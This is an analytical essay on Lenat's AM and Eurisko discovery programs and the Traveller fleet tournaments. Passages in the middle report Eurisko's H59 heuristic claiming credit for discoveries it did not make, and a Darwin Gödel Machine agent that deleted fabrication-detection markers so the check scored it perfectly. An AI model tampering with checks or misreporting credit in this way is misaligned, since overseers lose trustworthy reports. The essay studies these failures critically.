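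If a definition accepts collections whose members are all numbers, replacing "number" with "set" makes it accept collections whose members are all sets, which set theory uses constantly. This one-word edit produces both a working program and a sensible concept. In a definition that fills a page, the parts depend on one another in many more ways, so a random change usually breaks something. AM built new concepts out of old ones, so its definitions grew and its hit rate fell. Lenat gave Johnson a different explanation, blaming the decline on rules for sets that worked badly on numbers. Both causes may have contributed, but they call for different remedies.

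The new explanation made AM's heuristics look less special. Lenat and Brown conceded that any system that produced enough short Lisp programs would produce some that an observer could interpret as equally sophisticated mathematics. They found this interesting and suggested looking for other languages in which short random strings are likely to be useful. They also asked "where the meaning really resides" in AM's concepts. If a program that tests whether two lists have the same length is two lines long, finding it takes little skill, and the remaining task is to notice that it is worth keeping.

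Whether the fit between Lisp and mathematics counts as a person's judgment depends on the part considered. Lenat had no role in creating Lisp, which McCarthy had designed years earlier with ties to the foundations of mathematics, and Lenat says that AM benefited from the fit "fortuitously". The syntactic distance from AM's starting point to a given definition also doesn't depend on anyone's taste in mathematics. Haase estimated in his memo that AM's first definition of multiplication was only one syntactic step from its starting point, and the operation that finds divisors only five.

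The distance does, however, depend on where the program starts, and Lenat wrote the starting definitions. AM reached "same length", and from there numbers, by deleting one comparison from a recursive definition of list equality. Two other correct definitions would not have put numbers a single edit away. Lenat could have defined equality for sets by saying that every member of the first belongs to the second and every member of the second belongs to the first. Deleting either half of that definition gives the subset relation, which is just as fundamental but does not lead toward numbers. He could also have called Lisp's built-in equality test, which would have left AM no condition to delete.

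So the high hit rate seems to be due to the nature of Lisp and elementary mathematics, while AM's arrival at numbers in particular owed something to how Lenat had written one definition. He probably did not write it that way to lead AM to numbers, since comparing first elements and then remainders is the ordinary way to define such a function in Lisp.

Lenat was lucky that Lisp fitted AM's mathematics, but no existing language fitted heuristics as well. For Eurisko he therefore built a new one, "partly by design and partly by evolution", in which small changes usually made sense. He decided which parts a heuristic should have after seeing which changes failed, so the fit between a heuristic's form and its meaning was largely his own work.

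Haase considered the Lisp explanation correct but incomplete. He argued that an exhaustive search would eventually have found multiplication and divisors, and that the important steps were AM's defining numbers, defining primes and identifying primes as interesting. These concepts focused the later search and allowed people, Lenat in particular, to relate AM's output to mathematics they already knew.

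### Explanations that nobody tested

*Lenat's AM program* (Dietterich, 1987) pointed out that Lenat had by then explained AM in three ways. In his thesis, Lenat credited the heuristics and blamed AM's eventual failure on its inability to make new ones. Lenat and Brown credited the representation of concepts in Lisp. Then Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford colleague, wrote that the real limit was the lack of "consensus reality", the huge stock of everyday knowledge people share. Dietterich complained that nobody had rigorously tested any of these explanations, so that more than ten years after AM no one knew why it had worked.

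He offered a fourth explanation, which he was then testing. He thought AM succeeded because its operators for creating concepts generated a space dense in interesting mathematics. Good heuristics would then matter little, because a brute-force search would take only polynomially more computation, not exponentially more. The Lisp representation wouldn't matter either, because AM hardly ever edited the inside of a definition. Everyday knowledge would also be irrelevant, since AM had succeeded without it.

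Dietterich's evidence came from Weimin Shen, a student at Carnegie Mellon University. Shen had devised a set of operators that rediscovered many of AM's concepts by brute force, without operating on the internal form of the starting concepts. Dietterich's list of these concepts includes addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, squaring, square roots, exponentiation and logarithms. This is the best evidence that the space AM searched was rich in concepts regardless of who explored it. But the list contains only operations, with no primes or conjectures. It therefore fits Haase's view that operations are easy to find, and that it is harder to define the right classes of objects and notice that they matter. Shen also chose his operators when AM's discoveries were already known.

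Haase's working paper gives a reason to doubt that brute force could go much further. The number of results is manageable if a program combines only the concepts it started with. AM's 115 concepts form 115 × 115 = 13,225 ordered pairs, so an operator that joins two concepts can produce at most that many new ones. If the program keeps them all and repeats the process, it has 13,340 concepts and about 178 million pairs. Brute force can reach concepts one or two rounds from the start. To go further, a program has to discard most of the results between rounds, which AM did using its ratings. Dietterich's hypothesis is thus most plausible for simple operations such as multiplication and least plausible for the conjectures at the end of AM's run.

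Lenat and Dietterich also disagree about what AM did. Lenat says its basic actions were changes to Lisp code, while Dietterich says such changes were very rare. The disagreement is partly about words, because Lenat counts combining two functions as a change to code, even though it leaves the inside of both intact. In the published route to the primes, only the loosening of equality clearly alters the inside of a definition. The later steps repeat an operation, invert it or pick out extreme cases. On this record, Dietterich is right that such changes were rare, but the one exception led to numbers, and everything after it depended on it.

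If AM's heuristics led it to its discoveries, most of the credit goes to the rules that Lenat wrote and to AM's use of them. But if the space it searched was dense with interesting concepts, a program with poor judgment would have found many of the same things. In that case AM's own judgment counts for less, and much of the credit goes to elementary mathematics and to whoever chose the operators.

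One way to test whether AM made its own discoveries is to reimplement it, but few people tried. Ritchie (1991), in *Learning from am*, noted that very little later work had built on the apparent breakthrough, and asked why AM's behavior had been so hard to replicate or extend. The main exception is Haase, who wrote the first version of his program Cyrano almost directly from Lenat's descriptions of AM and Eurisko, so the descriptions were good enough to build from. By April 1986, Cyrano could start from definitions of set operations and arrive at numbers and several operations on them. Haase continued this work in his doctoral thesis, *Invention and exploration in discovery* (1990).

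Cyrano shows that a program could follow the route from sets to numbers without Lenat running it. It is weaker evidence that a program can find the route without help, because Haase knew where it led. He had also seen where AM got stuck, so he replaced CANONIZE with a version that builds the groups themselves, such as the class of all lists with five elements, which the program could then work with. Lenat had similarly added some of AM's own heuristics after watching it go wrong.

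## How Eurisko credited its own heuristics, and how that credit went wrong

AM used its heuristics to rate concepts but had no way to rate the heuristics themselves. A heuristic that led to poor choices about numbers kept doing so until Lenat rewrote it. Eurisko stored its heuristics as units, so it could raise or lower a heuristic's Worth, delete the heuristic, or make a new one from it.

*Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* (Lenat, 1983) describes the model behind Eurisko as a cycle. The program gathers examples of its newest concepts, looks for patterns, tests hypotheses, and defines new concepts that make the useful hypotheses shorter to state. After seeing how AM behaved, Lenat added two less frequent steps. The program occasionally turns its experience into new heuristics, and more rarely it changes the kinds of slots that hold its knowledge. Heuristics guide every step, including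 the creation of new heuristics, so a mistake in rating them affects the steps that follow.

### What the program recorded about each rule

One of Eurisko's rules for chip design, H65, recommends that any simulation of a device include the thermal motion of the particles that carry the current. Lenat, Sutherland and Gibbons print the whole unit in *Heuristic Search for New Microcircuit Structures*. A slot called IfPotentiallyRelevant holds a quick test of whether the rule might apply, and IfTrulyRelevant holds a more careful one. Several Then slots hold the actions. Other slots record 12 successful runs, averaging 89 seconds, and one failure after 16 seconds. The rule's Worth had risen from 700 to 750. Lenat created the rule by copying an older one and editing it.

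Eurisko updated such records in what Lenat calls a post-mortem. After each rule, the program recorded the time and memory used and any new units. After each task, it also checked how many rules had succeeded and whether the user was probably still interested, according to its model of the user. A failed task usually went back on the agenda, along with new tasks that might help it succeed next time. Heuristics could use all these records. Very general methods, such as generating candidates and testing them, seldom produced anything useful, and their Worths ended up fairly low.

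The processor times in these records are objective, but "success" can mean very little. For the slot in which a heuristic makes conjectures, Eurisko counted how often the code ran and how often it stopped with an error, so a rule could have a perfect record there without ever producing a worthwhile conjecture. To judge a rule, the program also had to rate what the rule produced.

### Worth and MyWorth

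Eurisko kept two ratings for many of its units. Worth estimated how valuable something was in its own domain, and MyWorth estimated how useful the unit had been to the program. The prefix "My" marked slots that described the unit as a piece of data. For example, in the unit for the energy gun, a weapon in Traveller, MyCreator recorded the person or heuristic that made the unit, while a plain Creator slot would have recorded the gun's inventor.

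The energy gun's two ratings, Worth and MyWorth, both started at 500. Its Worth fell to 100 because, over many simulated battles, ships with enough armor proved invulnerable to it. Nearly all ships soon carried that armor, and ships that relied on energy guns lost. Its MyWorth fell only to 400, because Eurisko had spent time looking for analogies between energy guns and other weapons and had found little. MyWorth also reflected how compact a unit was and how many of its variants had been fruitful.

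Eurisko concluded from the energy gun's decline that a weapon unable to hit anything at one range is probably not worth buying in large numbers. Energy guns do miss at long range, but their main problem was armor. Lenat called the inference mistaken, though he thought the resulting heuristic was a good one. The battles had correctly shown that the weapon was poor, but Eurisko got the reason wrong, and a person had to notice the error.

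According to Johnson, every MyCreator slot held Lenat's name when the Traveller work began, and more and more slots later held the names of heuristics. The slots show which process created each unit, but they are a poor measure of who had the ideas. For example, Eurisko automatically made over a hundred units with names like FocusOnEnergyGun, each for a concept Lenat had entered by hand. These units served as tasks on the agenda and as places to keep records.

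Heuristics are harder to rate than weapons. A battle can test a fleet that a heuristic helped to design, but the result also depends on the other heuristics involved. Eurisko therefore had to record which heuristic had led to which result, and its ratings could be no more accurate than those records.

### H12 and the rules it left behind

Lenat's most detailed example of Eurisko learning about heuristics concerns a rule called H12. Another heuristic was to try generalizing any operation that had succeeded many times, as H12 had, so Eurisko added the task to its agenda. It later replaced the AND joining the conditions in H12's quick test with OR, and kept the result as a new heuristic, H12′.

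This change makes a test much easier to pass. If two independent conditions each hold half the time, both hold together a quarter of the time, but at least one holds three-quarters of the time. H12′ passed its quick test much more often than H12, but it passed the careful test no more often, and its quick test took about as long to run. H12′ therefore used extra time without doing anything new, and Eurisko deleted it.

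Eurisko then wrote a few new heuristics, each of which would have prevented the mistake. One prohibited replacing AND with OR in an If slot, another generalizing an IfPotentiallyRelevant slot, and a third changing the main connective in any slot. All three fit the one failure equally well, and most were likely to be wrong or too sweeping. Eurisko gave each rule only a limited chance of taking effect and recorded how it performed. It eventually kept the rule about AND and OR and a variant of the rule about IfPotentiallyRelevant.

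The internal score worked well here. Counts and running times showed that H12′ was useless, so nobody had to decide whether it was interesting. But the lesson was modest: it concerned editing slots that people had designed, and an experienced programmer could have supplied it. Lenat also doesn't give the figures used to choose which rules to keep. If he reviewed these rules as he reviewed the Traveller heuristics, his own judgment also affected the choice.

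A heuristic in Eurisko could also be applied to itself. One rule was to specialize anything that was sometimes useful but sometimes just took up a lot of time. The rule itself fit this description, so Eurisko made several narrower versions of it. One was to make extreme specializations of anything that was usually a waste of time. Lenat and colleagues call this version useful but don't report what it achieved.

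### Why heuristics had to be broken up first

Changing one word in H12 produced a working rule because the word was part of a short test with a known purpose. Early Eurisko's page-long rules had no such small pieces. Each rule consisted mainly of an IF slot and a THEN slot, with one block of Lisp in each, but the operations for changing code worked best on pieces of about two lines.

Lenat and his colleagues looked for code that many heuristics shared. Many rules printed a message near the end of a run, for example, so they created a slot called ThenFinallyPrint, moved the messages there, and removed the print commands from the THEN slots. They did the same with other kinds of tests and actions until no general IF or THEN slot remained. This reduced the average piece of code from 60 lines to 3.

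One such change affected the heuristic H65. Its quick test used to include a line of code that checked whether the current task was to simulate a physical device. Many other heuristics had similar lines, so Eurisko made a new slot called IfSimulating, where H65's entry is just "PhysicalDevice". The program can reconstruct the full test when needed. Replacing that entry with another category gives a meaningful new rule, whereas a random change to the old code would probably have broken it.

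People began this redesign. Lenat dates the idea to 1979, three years after the project started. Eurisko later contributed to it, using heuristics for recognizing an overloaded slot. One of these is to divide a slot that holds three times as many entries as the average. By Lenat's count, Eurisko defined about one new kind of slot for every seven new heuristics it found.

Lenat and colleagues call the new slots Eurisko's main new source of power. Haase also concluded from this work that a discovery program needs a representation whose form closely fits its meaning. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is a comparison of early and late versions of a program that changed in many other ways over six years. No reported ablation ran Eurisko on one of its later tasks with the old two-slot heuristics. If the explanation is right, much of Eurisko's hit rate was due to the people who designed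 the first slots and showed how to divide them.

The redesign also helped more with conditions than with actions. Most of the new heuristics differed from their parents in their If slots, and very few successful ones differed in their Then slots. H65's main actions were still substantial pieces of Lisp. Eurisko thus mostly learned when to use actions that people had written, and seldom learned new ones.

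### H59 and the protected code

One of the first heuristics that Eurisko made, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999, almost the maximum. Lenat and his colleagues were excited, but they couldn't see what made it so valuable. They monitored it and found that whenever a new conjecture with a high Worth appeared, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. Eurisko then raised H59's Worth, although H59 had contributed nothing to these conjectures.

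H59 changed only the record of where the conjectures came from, not how Eurisko calculated Worth, and the conjectures may well have deserved their high ratings. Eurisko's internal score gave no sign of a fault, since H59 scored among the best heuristics in the system. People investigated because they couldn't explain such a high score. A rule that did the same thing less often and reached only 700 might have escaped notice.

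Lenat found this kind of manipulation particularly hard to prevent, because heuristics had full access to Eurisko's code, including any safeguard he might add. He finally set aside a small body of code that the rest of the system could not modify. This gave Eurisko a partly grounded signal, but it also limited self-modification in a program designed to be modifiable throughout. Lenat doesn't describe what the protected code checked or how well it worked.

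In what Lenat called a "daring but ill-advised experiment", Eurisko produced a heuristic for removing all machine-made heuristics, on the grounds that they were bad. This heuristic was itself machine-made, and it was among the first that Eurisko deleted, which ended the problem. The rule was nearly right about the project's early years, when almost every new heuristic was useless, but it would have removed the few good ones too. Lenat credits luck, not any safeguard, with preventing this.

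### Eurisko's changes to its own code

Eurisko represented its control procedure, which chose topics, tasks and rules, as units like any other. Lenat originally did this so that the program could improve the procedure. It helped Eurisko explain what it was doing and detect rules that ran too long or got stuck in a loop. But Eurisko's attempts to modify its own control code always introduced bugs, which Lenat blamed on the program's inadequate mastery of programming and of models of learning.

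Eurisko did slightly better with ordinary functions. Lisp has a fast test, EQ, for whether two expressions are the same object in memory, and a more thorough test, EQUAL, for whether they have the same contents. Eurisko conjectured from examples that EQ was a special case of EQUAL, and tried running EQ first to save time. To Lenat's surprise, EQUAL did become faster. The cause was a small bug in Interlisp-D, soon fixed, that made EQUAL slow when both inputs were the same object. The measured running time confirmed that Eurisko had found something Lenat didn't know.

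Eurisko then looked for places in its own code where it could use EQ in place of EQUAL. Another heuristic encouraged this by recommending that a faster function replace a slower one if it could "often" do the same job. Most of the replacements were bugs, although a few were improvements. Timing the new code could show that it was faster but not that it still gave the right answers.

One of these self-made "improvements" caused Eurisko to misjudge a chip design. Lenat and colleagues published a drawing of a device that Eurisko had classified as a flip-flop, a circuit that stores one bit. The design lacked a column of parts that it needed, but Eurisko had introduced a bug into the code that checks array bounds, so it assumed the column was there. Unlike H59, this error did not involve credit for a rule, but it also made a result look better than it was.

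### The same problem in a recent system

More than forty years later, *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reported a failure much like H59's. The paper's system starts with a coding agent, a program that uses a language model to read, write and run code. The agent edits its own code to produce new versions, and the system tests each version on programming tasks. Working versions go into an archive, and any of them can become the parent of later ones. The language model and the procedure for choosing parents stay the same.

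In the main experiment, 80 rounds raised the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks, from 20 to 50 percent. Zhang and colleagues also ran an ablation in which the original agent made all the changes, so improved versions could not take over the editing. The gains then tapered off quickly. The comparison is better evidence of self-improvement than Lenat offered for Eurisko, because it separates the effect of better editors from the effect of trying many edits. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that assigns credit differently, guiding its search by the productivity of whole family lines. MyWorth similarly took account of a unit's fruitful variants.

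The tampering happened in a smaller experiment on a fault in the language model. When its input was very long, the model sometimes wrote text that looked like tool use, including invented test results, without running anything. Zhang and colleagues asked the system to fix this. On each of three tasks, a version of the system could earn one point for avoiding fabrications and, if it did, another for using real tools every time it called the model. The final score was the average across tasks, with a maximum of 2.

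To detect fabrications, the researchers had the agent's code insert special markers whenever a tool really ran. If these markers appeared in the model's ordinary text, the model was imitating a tool. One version, only two modifications away from the original, scored a perfect 2.0. It had removed the code that recorded the markers, despite instructions not to change them, so the check could not detect the fabrications, which continued. The best version that had not tampered with the check scored 1.67, or five of the six possible points.

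Zhang and colleagues hid the checking functions from the agent while it edited itself, and they found that tampering was more common when they didn't. Hiding these functions was not enough, because the agent could edit the code that produced the markers. H59 had likewise left the scoring procedure alone and changed the records it relied on. Protected code therefore needs to cover the evidence for a score as well as the calculation. Both systems gave their highest marks to a fault, and people had to examine how the score was produced to recognize it. Zhang and colleagues suggest building in an unmodifiable part that could evaluate the rest of the system and halt it, which resembles Lenat's solution.

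### Mathematics and chip design

In mathematics, Eurisko started with AM's initial concepts and 50 heuristics that covered most of what AM's 243 had done. Lenat had condensed the old set with W. W. Bledsoe and Herbert Simon. They began in 1978, so they could draw on what AM had already shown. Lenat wasn't surprised that Eurisko repeated many of AM's results.

Eurisko started with about 200 mathematical concepts. It considered a thousand new ones and rated 200 of them interesting, including 11 heuristics and 7 types of slots. By its own ratings, 20 percent of the new concepts were interesting, and about 1 percent were interesting heuristics.

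The human inspection that confirmed these ratings is evidence only about the concepts that Eurisko accepted. Lenat doesn't mention any inspection of the other 800, so nobody can say how many good ideas the program rejected. His description of the 11 heuristics as valuable and specific is also hard to reconcile with his concession that Eurisko devised no powerful ones for set theory or number theory. Perhaps the 11 were useful without being powerful, or dealt with functions and algorithms in general.

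A heuristic Lenat prints supports the second reading. The rule is to look for a fast way to compute an inverse function if the program will use it even once. Eurisko had found that multiplying numbers was quick but its inverse, listing all the factorizations of a number, was slow. The running times supported the rule, and Lenat thought Eurisko would have done better with it from the beginning. But the efficient factoring method came from Lenat's hand-smoothing, so anything Eurisko later built on the smoothed concepts depended partly on his work.

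Chip design offered a more independent test. James Gibbons, a Stanford professor, had begun making chips with several layers of circuitry, and nobody yet knew the best ways to design them. Eurisko would assemble a device, simulate its output for different inputs, try to match this behavior to a known function, and evaluate the result. People supplied the criteria, such as size, speed, power consumption and ease of production.

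At first Eurisko worked with electric fields and the movement of charge through different materials. It soon reproduced several well-known devices, including the junction diode and a common type of transistor. Lenat and colleagues explain that these devices were easy to find because the building blocks had been chosen with them in mind. The rediscoveries therefore show that the system worked, but not that it could invent anything.

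Accounts differ on what happened next. In his 1983 paper, Lenat writes that Gibbons found this level of description too low and that the team moved up to the paths along which current flows. The earlier article reports that describing devices only by their paths proved too abstract, because many of the designs could not be built. The team then settled on devices made of equal-sized blocks, or "tiles". In both accounts, people changed the level of description, and that level determined what Eurisko could find and how easily.

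An exhaustive search through tile arrangements produced few useful designs, apart from a compact flip-flop found by luck during a week-long run. When the team had Eurisko use heuristics instead, a rule for making designs symmetrical led almost immediately to a device that computes two logical functions at once using only seven regions of material. Gibbons successfully fabricated the design in April 1982. This is much stronger evidence than a high Worth, because no change to Eurisko's code or records could make a faulty device work in the laboratory. However, the symmetry rule was available so early in the experiment that people had probably supplied it.

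Lenat estimated that one in 500 plausible candidates was interesting, but this counts only devices that Eurisko had considered worth examining. The figure therefore depends on the heuristics that proposed the candidates, the criteria for judging them, and the choice of tiles, and we can't tell from it how much each contributed. Lenat put the computing time for chip design at more than 10,000 hours, ten times that for Traveller, so even a low hit rate could produce a good number of interesting devices.

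The exhaustive and guided searches both used tiles, so comparing them is the closest thing to an ablation in this work. The comparison suggests that the heuristics helped a great deal, but it rests largely on one striking device, and the published accounts don't compare how many candidates each search examined. Lenat reports a similar contrast in a simulation of biological evolution, where the animals hardly improved when mutations were random but improved quickly when heuristics guided them, though he gives no figures for this either.

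## How the Traveller fleets were designed, night by night

Eurisko's best chip design was unproven until a laboratory showed that it worked. In the war game Traveller, Eurisko could test a design within minutes by simulating a battle, and a public tournament then tested the result against opponents Lenat hadn't chosen. The Traveller work is therefore better evidence about the program, independent of Lenat's opinion, than anything else he reported.

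### The game

In the Trillion Credit Squadron version of Traveller, each player designs a fleet of futuristic warships on a budget of a trillion credits and then fights other players' fleets. According to Lenat, the rules about costs, limits and trade-offs fill more than a hundred pages. A player first designs individual ships, choosing their armor, weapons, fuel, backup systems and agility, which makes a ship harder to hit, among other features. The player then combines up to 100 ships into a fleet, which has to meet further conditions. For example, some ships must be able to take on and process fuel, and together they must carry at least a tenth of the fleet's fuel.

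By Lenat's figures, a ship has about 50 parameters with around ten possible values each. That makes 10^50 combinations per ship, before the rules exclude any, so no computer could try them all. Lenat also considered most of the battles "tactically trivial", because the two designs largely decided the outcome. A program that was good at design could therefore win without being good at maneuver.

The publisher, Game Designers' Workshop, ran the tournaments that Eurisko entered at the Origins convention, on the July 4 weekends of 1981 and 1982. Each had six rounds, and one loss eliminated a player. Lenat writes that the first victory made Eurisko the ranking player in the United States. However, *Note to Self* (2025), a post on a wargaming blog, lists three national competitions for this game in 1981, with three different winners and no play-off. The blogger thinks Eurisko's fleet would have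 beaten the other two winners' conventional fleets.

### What Lenat typed in

Most of the 146 units that Lenat added by hand for this task describe things in the game, such as weapons, defensive screens and the many kinds of damage a ship can suffer. A few are more general, such as Game and Fleet. The units for the energy gun show how he worked. He created the first at 4:19 p.m. on June 4, 1981, a month before the tournament, by editing the unit for a nuclear missile. Fourteen minutes later he made a second, which held the gun's chances of hitting, by editing the equivalent unit for missiles.

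Three of the 146 units were heuristics for managing a simulation. One checked whether a battle was over, another tried to predict how it would end, and the third looked for endless loops. They worked partly by comparing the strengths of the two sides after each round. If one side was always ahead and its lead kept growing, Eurisko could declare it the winner without finishing the battle. If the strengths hardly changed for several rounds, it could declare a draw.

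Lenat also supplied a starting fleet of twenty large ships. Each was fairly fast and moderately armored, with some small weapons and one enormous gun called a spinal mount. The design was close to what most other entrants brought and to the optimum the game's designers had calculated.

Finally, he chose the topic, Games, by pointing to it with a cursor. Eurisko continued from there using its general machinery. One of the new units, PlayTravellerFleetBattle, had no examples, so an existing heuristic proposed finding some. A few tasks ranked higher, so Eurisko first spent time working out how games in general differ from two-person games. It then began to design fleets, because an example of a fleet battle requires two fleets and a fight between them.

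### From one battle to the next

Eurisko produced new fleets by altering old ones, using many operators that changed such things as the number of ships, their size or their weapons. It discarded any fleet that broke the game's rules before simulating a battle, which took between 2 and 30 minutes.

After each battle, Eurisko listed the differences between the two fleets, which were often small differences in the design of particular ships. It then formed many general rules, each of which would on its own have led it to choose the winner's design over the loser's.

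Suppose a fleet of 30 heavily armored ships beats a fleet of 25 lightly armored ones. It might have won because it had more ships or because it had thicker armor, so "prefer more ships" and "prefer thicker armor" are both candidate rules. Eurisko first checked such rules against its records of earlier battles, which might already include one where the fleet with more ships lost. If both rules passed, it designed new fleets to test them against each other, such as one with more ships and thin armor and another with fewer ships and thick armor, and simulated a battle between them.

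Sometimes fleet A beat B, B beat C, and C beat A. Eurisko then kept all the rules involved but lowered their Worth. It treated this circular result as a sign that small changes would no longer help, and tried a very different fleet next.

The first changes were random, but they soon showed that fleets did better with more ships, more armor, and smaller ships. Each new fleet had to beat the previous one and a few randomly chosen ancestors. Eurisko turned the lessons into specific rules that restricted later changes, so it spent less and less time on the kinds of fleet that had lost.

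Lenat says this way of framing and testing rules used no new techniques. He attributes its apparent power to a representation that suited rules about ship design. People had done much of the work on that representation, as they had in Eurisko's other domains. But whether a proposed change led to a stronger fleet depended on the battles.

### The morning review

Lenat usually ran Eurisko overnight on one or more Xerox 1100s, personal computers built to run Lisp. After every 12 hours or so of machine time, he deleted the heuristics he thought invalid or undesirable and favored those he understood. Johnson adds that Lenat encouraged the conjectures that seemed most fruitful.

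By the time Lenat finished his paper in late 1982, Eurisko had spent 1,300 hours of processor time on the task. If he reviewed every run, and did so every 12 hours on average, there were at most about 108 reviews. If the interval was closer to ten hours, the maximum would be 130. If he always used two machines overnight, each morning review would have covered about 24 machine-hours, and the total would fall to about 54.

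Even if the full design runs began only after Lenat had entered the main weapons, the dates on the energy gun suggest that he had about 30 nights before the first tournament on the July 4 weekend, and so about 30 morning reviews. Johnson writes that the winning fleet emerged after weeks of work and some 10,000 battles. Even at two minutes each, those battles would take 333 hours, nearly all of the 360 hours that one machine could run in 30 nights of 12 hours. Unless the 10,000 battles include later work, Lenat must have had several machines running on many of those nights, or used them in the daytime too.

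Between two reviews, the simulator produced far more battle results than Lenat could have worked out himself. A machine that ran only battles for 12 hours could complete between 24 and 360 of them. But a review could affect every later battle, because the rules Lenat kept determined which fleets Eurisko designed. Deleting a rule such as "prefer thicker armor" could have kept the program from building fleets that thicker armor would have made strong, even though it would not have changed the result of a battle between the same two fleets.

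Of the two grounds for deletion, "undesirable" also left more room for opinion. It could cover anything Lenat disliked, whereas anyone who knew the rules of the game could check whether a heuristic was invalid. Lenat had a practical reason to favor heuristics he understood. H59 had earned a nearly perfect Worth by assigning itself credit for other heuristics' discoveries, which showed that a mysterious success could come from a fault. But the same policy could have deprived Eurisko of a good heuristic that was hard to understand. Lenat published no list of what he deleted or rewarded, so nobody can tell how often either happened.

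Lenat says that in his reviews he occasionally noticed errors in Eurisko's design rules that would have wasted "inordinate amounts of time" before the program corrected them. By that account, Eurisko would eventually have found the errors itself, and his help mainly sped it up. But Eurisko had only a month to prepare for the first tournament, and without his help it might not have had a winning fleet by then.

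### The fleet of 1981

Eurisko's first tournament fleet had 96 ships. *Note to Self* reproduces the full listing, which a Traveller magazine had published after the tournament. The main force was 75 identical ships of the Eurisko class, each of 11,100 tons, with heavy armor and many small missile batteries. Their hulls were "buffered planetoids", hollowed-out asteroids that cost little to build. The ships were also slow and clumsy. The other 21 ships were four Garters, four Cisors, three Quellers, seven Wasps and three Bees.

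Almost nothing remained of the starting fleet. Eurisko had gradually given up agility for armor and replaced the enormous guns with large numbers of small missile weapons. The new ships were small only compared with the largest ships in the game, which the blogger puts at about 75,000 tons.

Many of these choices fit a heuristic that Eurisko had derived from its experiments, which was to choose a "nearly—but not quite—extreme solution" in almost all situations. The main ships had an agility of 2, slightly above the minimum, and the fleet had 96 ships when the limit was 100. Most ships carried a single laser that was useless as a weapon but, under the game's somewhat unrealistic damage rules, could absorb a hit that would otherwise have destroyed something more valuable.

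The tonnages may follow the same pattern. A player in *The infamous Eurisko fleet from 1981*, a thread on another Traveller forum, says that ships of 20,000 tons or more are easier to hit. The Cisors weighed 19,980 tons and the Quellers 19,600.

Lenat gives another example of a design that exploited an exact number in the rules. A hit on the crew reduces it to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 370 falls to 100 and a crew of 82 falls to 10. Eurisko therefore designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, so the ship fought on as before. The 1981 listing gives the main ships a crew of 131, so Lenat's figures must come from another design. A crew of 131 would also fall only to 100.

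Eurisko found its strangest ships by accident. In one simulated battle, an otherwise awful fleet included a tiny, unarmored and extremely agile ship, which Lenat calls a lifeboat. It was the only survivor on its side, but the larger enemy ships missed it round after round, so its side could not be defeated. Eurisko turned this into a rule that every fleet should include such a ship.

A more general heuristic then led Eurisko to search for a ship that could destroy a lifeboat. The one it eventually found had no armor, the slowest engines that would move it, the largest possible guidance computer and a single giant accelerator weapon. This weapon is very easy to aim, but players usually ignored it because its broad beam glances off heavy armor. An ordinary warship would have destroyed the ship quickly, so it was useful only against an opponent who had also thought of the lifeboat.

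In the forum thread *CT Only*, a Traveller player named Pete takes the Wasps in the published listing to be the lifeboats and the Quellers to be the ships built to destroy them. Lenat's paper is less exact than the listing. It mentions one tiny defensive ship and "a couple" of lifeboat killers, while the listing has seven Wasps and three Quellers. The four Garters and three Quellers could each carry one Wasp, which accounts for all seven.

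Lenat doesn't explain how the first lifeboat got into the losing fleet. Random changes could have produced it. But the 146 hand-made units include Scooter, Juggernaut and Missler, which he doesn't explain but which sound like types of ship. If Scooter was a small, fast ship, the lifeboat may have descended from something Lenat typed in. Even then, a simulated battle revealed that the lifeboat could prevent defeat.

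### How the battles went

Most of Eurisko's opponents brought about 20 ships, each with a huge spinal gun, little armor, fairly high agility and many laser-type weapons. Lenat gives approximate numbers for how a battle most often went.

| Stage of the battle | Eurisko's ships | Opponent's ships |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 96 | 20 |
| After the first exchange of fire | 81 | 15 |
| After the second | 70 | 11 |
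| After the fourth | 46 | 1 |
| After the fifth | Not stated | 0 |

Eurisko gained the advantage in the first exchange even though it lost three ships for every one it sank, because the opponent lost a quarter of its fleet and Eurisko lost less than a sixth. With fewer ships left, the opponent could do less damage in the next exchange, so its position grew worse each time.

Pete explains the result with Lanchester's law, a simple model of combat in which a force's strength grows with the square of its numbers. Eurisko had 4.8 times as many ships as its opponent, so for an even fight, each opposing ship had to be about 23 (4.8 squared) times as effective as one of Eurisko's. In the first exchange, the opponent's 20 ships sank 15, or 0.75 each, while Eurisko's 96 ships sank 5, or about 0.05 each. Each opposing ship was therefore about 14 times as effective, which was less than the 23 times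 needed.

Johnson reports the same numbers for the tournament's first battle, in which the opponent had sunk fifty of Eurisko's ships after four rounds and lost nineteen of its own twenty. Few later battles lasted that long. The second opponent made some calculations and resigned without firing, and the next ones resigned in the first or second round. Most of Eurisko's battles took a few minutes, while other players' battles usually took two to four hours.

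The finalist had a fleet much like Eurisko's but had no ship like the fast lifeboat and nothing that could hit one. The rules allowed a player to withdraw damaged ships and repair them. Lenat explained that if Eurisko began to lose, he could leave only the lifeboat in the front line, repair all the other ships behind it, and in effect start the battle again. He could repeat this until Eurisko was winning, and then let the battle finish. The finalist made a few calculations and surrendered without a fight.

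A simulated battle had shown that the lifeboat could not lose, but Lenat himself put this argument to the opponent. He doesn't say whether Eurisko's simulations included withdrawal and repair. None of his 146 unit names refers to either, though another unit or the program's code could have covered them. Pete considers the tactic far beyond what was acceptable and thinks the referee should ideally have made the two fleets fight, in which case Eurisko might still have won. Since the fleets never fought, the final is weaker evidence of the fighting strength of Eurisko's fleet than the first battle.

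Some players have also argued that the fleet should never have qualified. The printed rules required a squadron to be able to jump a certain distance between stars, and Eurisko's ships met this requirement with drop tanks, extra fuel tanks that a ship can jettison. One player in *Trillion Credit Squadron, the 1981 tournament!*, another thread on Pete's forum, calls this a violation. Another replies that the tournaments allowed drop tanks until 1983. The reply is supported by Lenat's paper, which lists a ban on drop tanks among the changes planned for July 1983.

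### New rules and a new fleet

The tournament directors were unhappy that such a bizarre fleet had won, and they changed the rules for 1982 to remove the weaknesses it had exploited, including a ban on repairing damaged ships that made the lifeboat almost worthless. At least one of the 1982 changes was not a response to Eurisko, though retellings often present them all that way. According to a player who had read it, the *Trillion Credit Squadron* rulebook already set the maximum technology level at 12 for 1981, 13 for 1982 and 14 for 1983. Another player explains that power is much cheaper at level 13, which makes agility and spinal guns much cheaper too.

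Lenat told Johnson that the final rules came out only a week or so before the tournament, and that a week would not have been enough in 1981. At one review each morning, he could have done only about seven reviews in that time.

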